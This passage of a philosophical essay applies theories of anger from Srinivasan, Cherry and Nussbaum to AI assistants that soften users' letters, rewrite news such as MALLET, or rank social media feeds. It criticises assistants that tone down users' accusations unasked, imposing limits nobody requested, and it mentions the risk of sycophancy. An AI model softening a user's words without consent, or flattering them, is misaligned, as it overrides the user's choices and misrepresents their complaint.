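Anger can also mislead. Srinivasan discusses the philosopher Glen Pettigrove, who draws on psychological studies to argue that somebody angry about work is more likely to kick the cat and to believe the cat deserves it. Lorde also says that when another woman of colour angrily accuses her of something, answering with her own anger would only obscure what the woman has to tell her.

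Cherry builds on this speech in her book *The Case for Rage* (2021), where she calls constructive anger at racism "Lordean rage". In her interview with Ober (2021), *Anger as an appropriate power source for social justice*, she says such anger becomes inappropriate when it targets scapegoats or aims to eliminate people instead of unjust laws, practices or attitudes. According to Silva's *Review of Myisha Cherry's 'The Case for Rage'*, Cherry uses psychological research that links anger with eagerness to act, confidence and optimism about the outcome. An assistant that replaces anger with hopeful phrases could therefore weaken the kind of hope that leads people to act.

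Srinivasan holds that disproportionate anger isn't apt, but Cherry thinks intensity shouldn't count against anger at racism, because an apparent overreaction may follow countless earlier incidents. A model that sees a single message has little basis for judging whether the anger is disproportionate, since the message may describe what upset the person today and leave out the previous ten years. The model could at least ask about earlier incidents.

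Silva regrets that Cherry argues mostly "from the armchair" about whether anger works, and cites experiments that support Cherry's view. In some, people who faced another group's anger responded with empathy and understanding, and in others, angry messages won more support than neutral or hopeful ones. But the results depended on whether the recipients thought the anger was justified. So Buckley's warning was far too general, although nobody can be sure that anger will help a particular victim.

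### Nussbaum's case against anger

Nussbaum (2016), in *Anger and Forgiveness*, argues that anger is always flawed, even when the injustice is serious. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An angry person thinks that somebody has done a serious wrong, and that it would be good if the wrongdoer suffered for it somehow.
2. If they think the suffering will help restore what they lost, they are mistaken.
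3. If they care only about having lost status, humiliating the wrongdoer may work, but that is an obsessively narrow thing to care about.
4. Anger therefore involves either a false belief or a bad aim.

Nussbaum thinks a reasonable person soon moves on to asking what would actually do some good. She calls this shift the Transition. She accepts that anger can be useful as a signal of wrongdoing, as a motive and as a deterrent. She also approves of one rare kind, Transition-Anger, whose entire content is "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." (Thomason, in a review of *Anger and Forgiveness*, isn't sure that this is anger at all.)

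The best reply is that anger need not include a wish for suffering. Srinivasan gives the example of a friend who betrays you. You may want the friend to recognise the pain they caused, and recognising it may hurt, but you don't want them to break a leg. Nussbaum could answer that such anger is less common than people suppose, since she thinks most cases of Transition-Anger also contain a wish for payback. How common it is is partly an empirical question, and neither philosopher gives figures. A single letter can contain both kinds of anger, as when the tenant demands a safe room and also calls the landlord's staff parasites.

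Nussbaum's argument supports removing insults and fantasies of revenge, but not the mention of who was responsible, because she wants the law to deal with serious wrongs, and a court or regulator needs to know who did what. She recommends grief over blame mainly for intimate relationships, where she thinks continuing to blame someone for a loss damages love. A model that replaced outrage with sorrow in a letter to a school would be applying her advice about families and lovers to an institution.

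### The model's own voice

A company may give its assistant a calm manner. Srinivasan's argument is about victims and largely sets aside third parties with no connection to the wrong. Cherry warns white allies against making their own anger the centre of attention, and an assistant that expressed fury about the harassed girl would risk doing the same. Users don't need to consent to this calmness, but they should be able to ask for blunter replies. Published rules about tone, such as OpenAI's, help users see that the manner is the company's choice and not a judgment of their complaint.

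A calm assistant can still state plainly who is at fault. Giving advice is harder, because "stay calm and you'll get further" repeats the counterproductivity critique. Srinivasan compares it with telling women to avoid alcohol so that they won't be raped. The advice may reduce a risk, but it treats other people's wrongdoing as unchangeable. An assistant could give the girl's parent the same practical information without that implication by saying, "The head may dismiss an angry letter. That would be unfair, and it's up to you whether to risk it." To avoid sycophancy, it should also mention any weak points in the complaint.

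### Writing for a user

When a letter goes out in somebody's name, that person should set the tone, since they have to live with the result. Srinivasan considers a critic who says that victims may feel angry as long as they don't show it. She replies that for many people raising their voice is part of being angry, so the critic is asking them to retrain their emotions first. An assistant might seem to offer a way out of affective injustice, since a parent could type in a rage and send something composed.

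This does make calmness easier, but the recipient never sees the anger, so it can't convey how serious the wrong was. The parent still has to choose between showing it and getting results. In her 2025 interview, Srinivasan says she would now put more emphasis on how liberation movements train people to express anger effectively. Members of a movement practise this together for a shared aim. An assistant that softens letters by default doesn't give its users that training or a shared aim.

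Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a form of tone control that left the final decision to the writer. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people to discuss US gun regulation online and paired each with someone who disagreed. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. It intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, then a message on every other turn, and suggested three alternatives. These restated the partner's point, validated it ("I can see you care a lot about this issue") or made the message more polite. The writer could send or edit any of them, or keep the original.

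People whose partners had the assistant rated their conversations as better, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Both people in these pairs became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. The assistant did not measurably change anyone's position on gun policy. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length, so many got less help than the researchers intended.

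Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds. But they count only 899 original messages that a suggestion replaced, exactly half of 1,798, so the real acceptance rate is unclear.

The experiment is good evidence that optional rewording can improve an argument between strangers, but those strangers had not wronged each other. The reworded messages contained more hedging, agreement and positive emotion. Hedging does little harm in a debate about gun policy and much more in an accusation. The researchers checked that the messages stayed on the same topics, but that check wouldn't catch a weakened accusation, because "You ignored my daughter" and "I feel you may have overlooked my daughter" are on the same topic.

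Telling the recipient about AI help seems more important when the AI wrote a claim about the sender's attitude than when it corrected spelling. A partner who read "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may have felt understood because of a sentence that GPT-3 wrote and a stranger clicked on.

Later studies look beyond single conversations. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) notes that most earlier research assigned partners in advance, so it couldn't show whom people would choose to talk to afterwards. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that after ChatGPT appeared, political comments in an online community became more polarised in content but less hostile in tone. Hostility fell even in comments that the researchers classified as human-written, although the classifier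 may have missed some AI use.

Srinivasan argues that anger often backfires because of how other people choose to treat it. If human writers are becoming more courteous, readers may get used to courteous prose and be even quicker to dismiss a rare furious message.

A sensible default would preserve tone. An assistant asked to "polish" the parent's letter would fix the prose but keep the accusation, the demand and the strength of feeling. It would offer a calmer version separately, with a note of what it changed. Some people would then send angry letters that they later regretted. A prompt to reconsider could help them. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 judged whether a draft comment showed intellectual humility, and a message could then encourage the writer to consider how to show more. The writer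 does any rewriting, so the words stay their own. But someone with a justified accusation has no reason to sound humble about it, and the prompt could make them doubt something they know.

### Reporting other people's anger

Neither a model that summarises or rewrites a story nor its reader has any right to decide how angry the people in it were. This is the main problem with MALLET, a system that rewrites news to make it less upsetting. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, Inoshita (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini replace sensational words with neutral ones while keeping the facts. One version also added a sentence of background.

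A classifier divided the emotion in each text among anger, fear, sadness, joy, love and surprise. MALLET's "stimulus score" is the sum of the shares for anger, fear and surprise. Across 800 news texts, this score fell by 13% in the neutral version and 19% in the version with background. Anger accounted for most of the change, falling from 0.34 to 0.24. Joy rose from 0.37 to 0.42 in one version and 0.45 in the other, but this is poor evidence that the news became more cheerful, because the six shares must add up to 1.

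In one of Inoshita's examples, the rewriting changes "outrage" to "reported". If a headline writer added "outrage" to attract clicks, the reader loses almost nothing. But suppose the residents of a tower block were outraged because its owner had ignored their fire warnings. Their outrage is one of the facts. "Residents reported that the owner had ignored fire warnings" includes what the owner did but omits how the people at risk reacted. Even on Nussbaum's view, the reader has lost a useful signal. A system can remove hype and still keep a calm sentence such as "The residents were outraged."

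MALLET's checks on meaning could easily miss such a loss. One check tested whether the original text implied the rewrite, and it did for 95% of the neutral versions. But a rewrite that only leaves something out will usually pass, because "residents were outraged that the owner ignored warnings" implies "the owner ignored warnings". Another check measured overall similarity, which averaged about 0.85 out of 1 and might barely change if one word were lost. Inoshita had no human readers judge the results.

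MALLET hardly changed the stimulus scores of world news, because words like "attack" and "explosion" were needed to state the facts. The scores of business stories fell by 21% in the neutral version and by 30% in the version with background. A report of corporate misconduct may contain no violent words, so more of its force may depend on the reactions that MALLET tones down.

Readers can choose how calm MALLET makes a text and can still open the original, so it is reasonable as a reading aid. But their consent doesn't cover the residents whose anger it tones down. Labelling the text as toned down by software would at least stop readers from assuming that the residents were calm. When somebody's anger is central to a story, the safest default is to quote them. Quoting also guards against exaggeration, which matters because Cherry wants allies to amplify the anger of people of colour, not appropriate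 it.

MALLET's weekly advice is harder to defend. The advice for one simulated reader listed anger as their dominant emotion and suggested moving "toward science, technology, or positive stories". Each simulated reader was a random sample of 100 texts from the same pool, so they differed only by chance. More importantly, the system treated a large share of anger as unhealthy regardless of whether the week's news warranted it.

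### Deciding what others may see

A platform may protect its users from abuse, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how angry they may sound about a wrong. It can limit anger without removing any posts, by showing angry ones to fewer people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several ways of ordering social media feeds. One favoured posts with nuance, compassion and personal stories over posts with moral outrage, threats and attacks on people's identity. It reduced hostility between political camps by 0.042 standard deviations, compared with 0.027 for all the methods together. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a reduction of 0.042 would be about one point.

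That is a small gain for a ranking that treats moral outrage and threats as the same kind of problem. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy between groups. Across all the methods, participants felt cooler towards their own side, which might make it harder to organise against an injustice. Because the ranking changed several things at once, we also can't tell whether hiding outrage contributed to the improvement. A version that lowered only threats and identity attacks would be fairer, and comparing the two would answer that question.

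Srinivasan argues that keeping anger out of public life shuts out the people with most reason to be angry, and the higher rate at which classifiers and users flag accounts of racism fits that worry. A calmer feed is easier to justify when readers choose it for themselves than when it is the default for everybody, because a universal default affects who gets heard. Platforms should also tell writers when a post has lost reach because of its tone, so that they can contest the decision.

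### Threats, false accusations and incitement

Being justifiably angry doesn't give a person the right to threaten violence. Srinivasan says that wrongful violence is presumably wrong in itself and not because it backfires, so defending apt anger doesn't mean defending angry violence. An assistant can refuse to write a violent threat, but it should say what it has removed. It certainly shouldn't polish the threat, because changing "I'll come to your house" to "I look forward to discussing this in person" hides a warning that the recipient needs. In Chen and Chen's simulation, polishing hid most of the hostile writers from a toxicity ranking. The assistant should leave in legal threats such as "I'll take you to court."

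Whether a threat should be kept or removed can depend on the model's role. If a woman asks an assistant to summarize her former partner's messages for the police, it should quote every threat exactly. A platform that finds the same threats in a public post should usually take them down and keep a copy as evidence.

Softening the tone of a false accusation is a poor substitute for checking the facts. In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so a polite false accusation may do more harm than a furious one that readers dismiss. An assistant usually can't tell whether an accusation is true, but it can help the writer separate what they saw from what they infer. The writer may know only that "the money disappeared while she was alone in the office," and "she stole it" would be an inference. If they saw her take it, the assistant has no reason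 to add "allegedly" to their own statement, but a news summary should attribute the accusation to them instead of repeating it as fact.

Srinivasan thinks anger based on a reasonable mistake is excusable but not apt, so an assistant can correct the mistake without treating the person as malicious. Platforms have a harder choice, because a false accusation against a private person can spread before anybody checks it. Holding back every post that names someone would protect some innocent people, but it would also silence the harassed girl if she named the boys responsible.

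Incitement can combine a justified grievance with a call to harm people. Cherry's conditions help here because they rule out attacks on scapegoats and attempts to eliminate people. A model could write a speech that condemns a council for ignoring fire warnings, names the officials responsible and tells the crowd to fill the next public meeting. It should refuse to add the officials' home addresses. The line "make them afraid to come to work" is harder to judge. It could be ordinary rhetoric at a peaceful rally but dangerous outside an official's office at night, and the model may not know where the user will give the speech. The model could instead suggest "make them answer for this on Tuesday", which keeps the blame and gives the crowd something lawful to do.

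Excessive caution could also increase the risk of violence. Silva cites research finding that angry people typically became aggressive only when they had run out of other options and thought their opponents would never change. If assistants soften every complaint and platforms hide every outraged post, some people may conclude they have reached that point.
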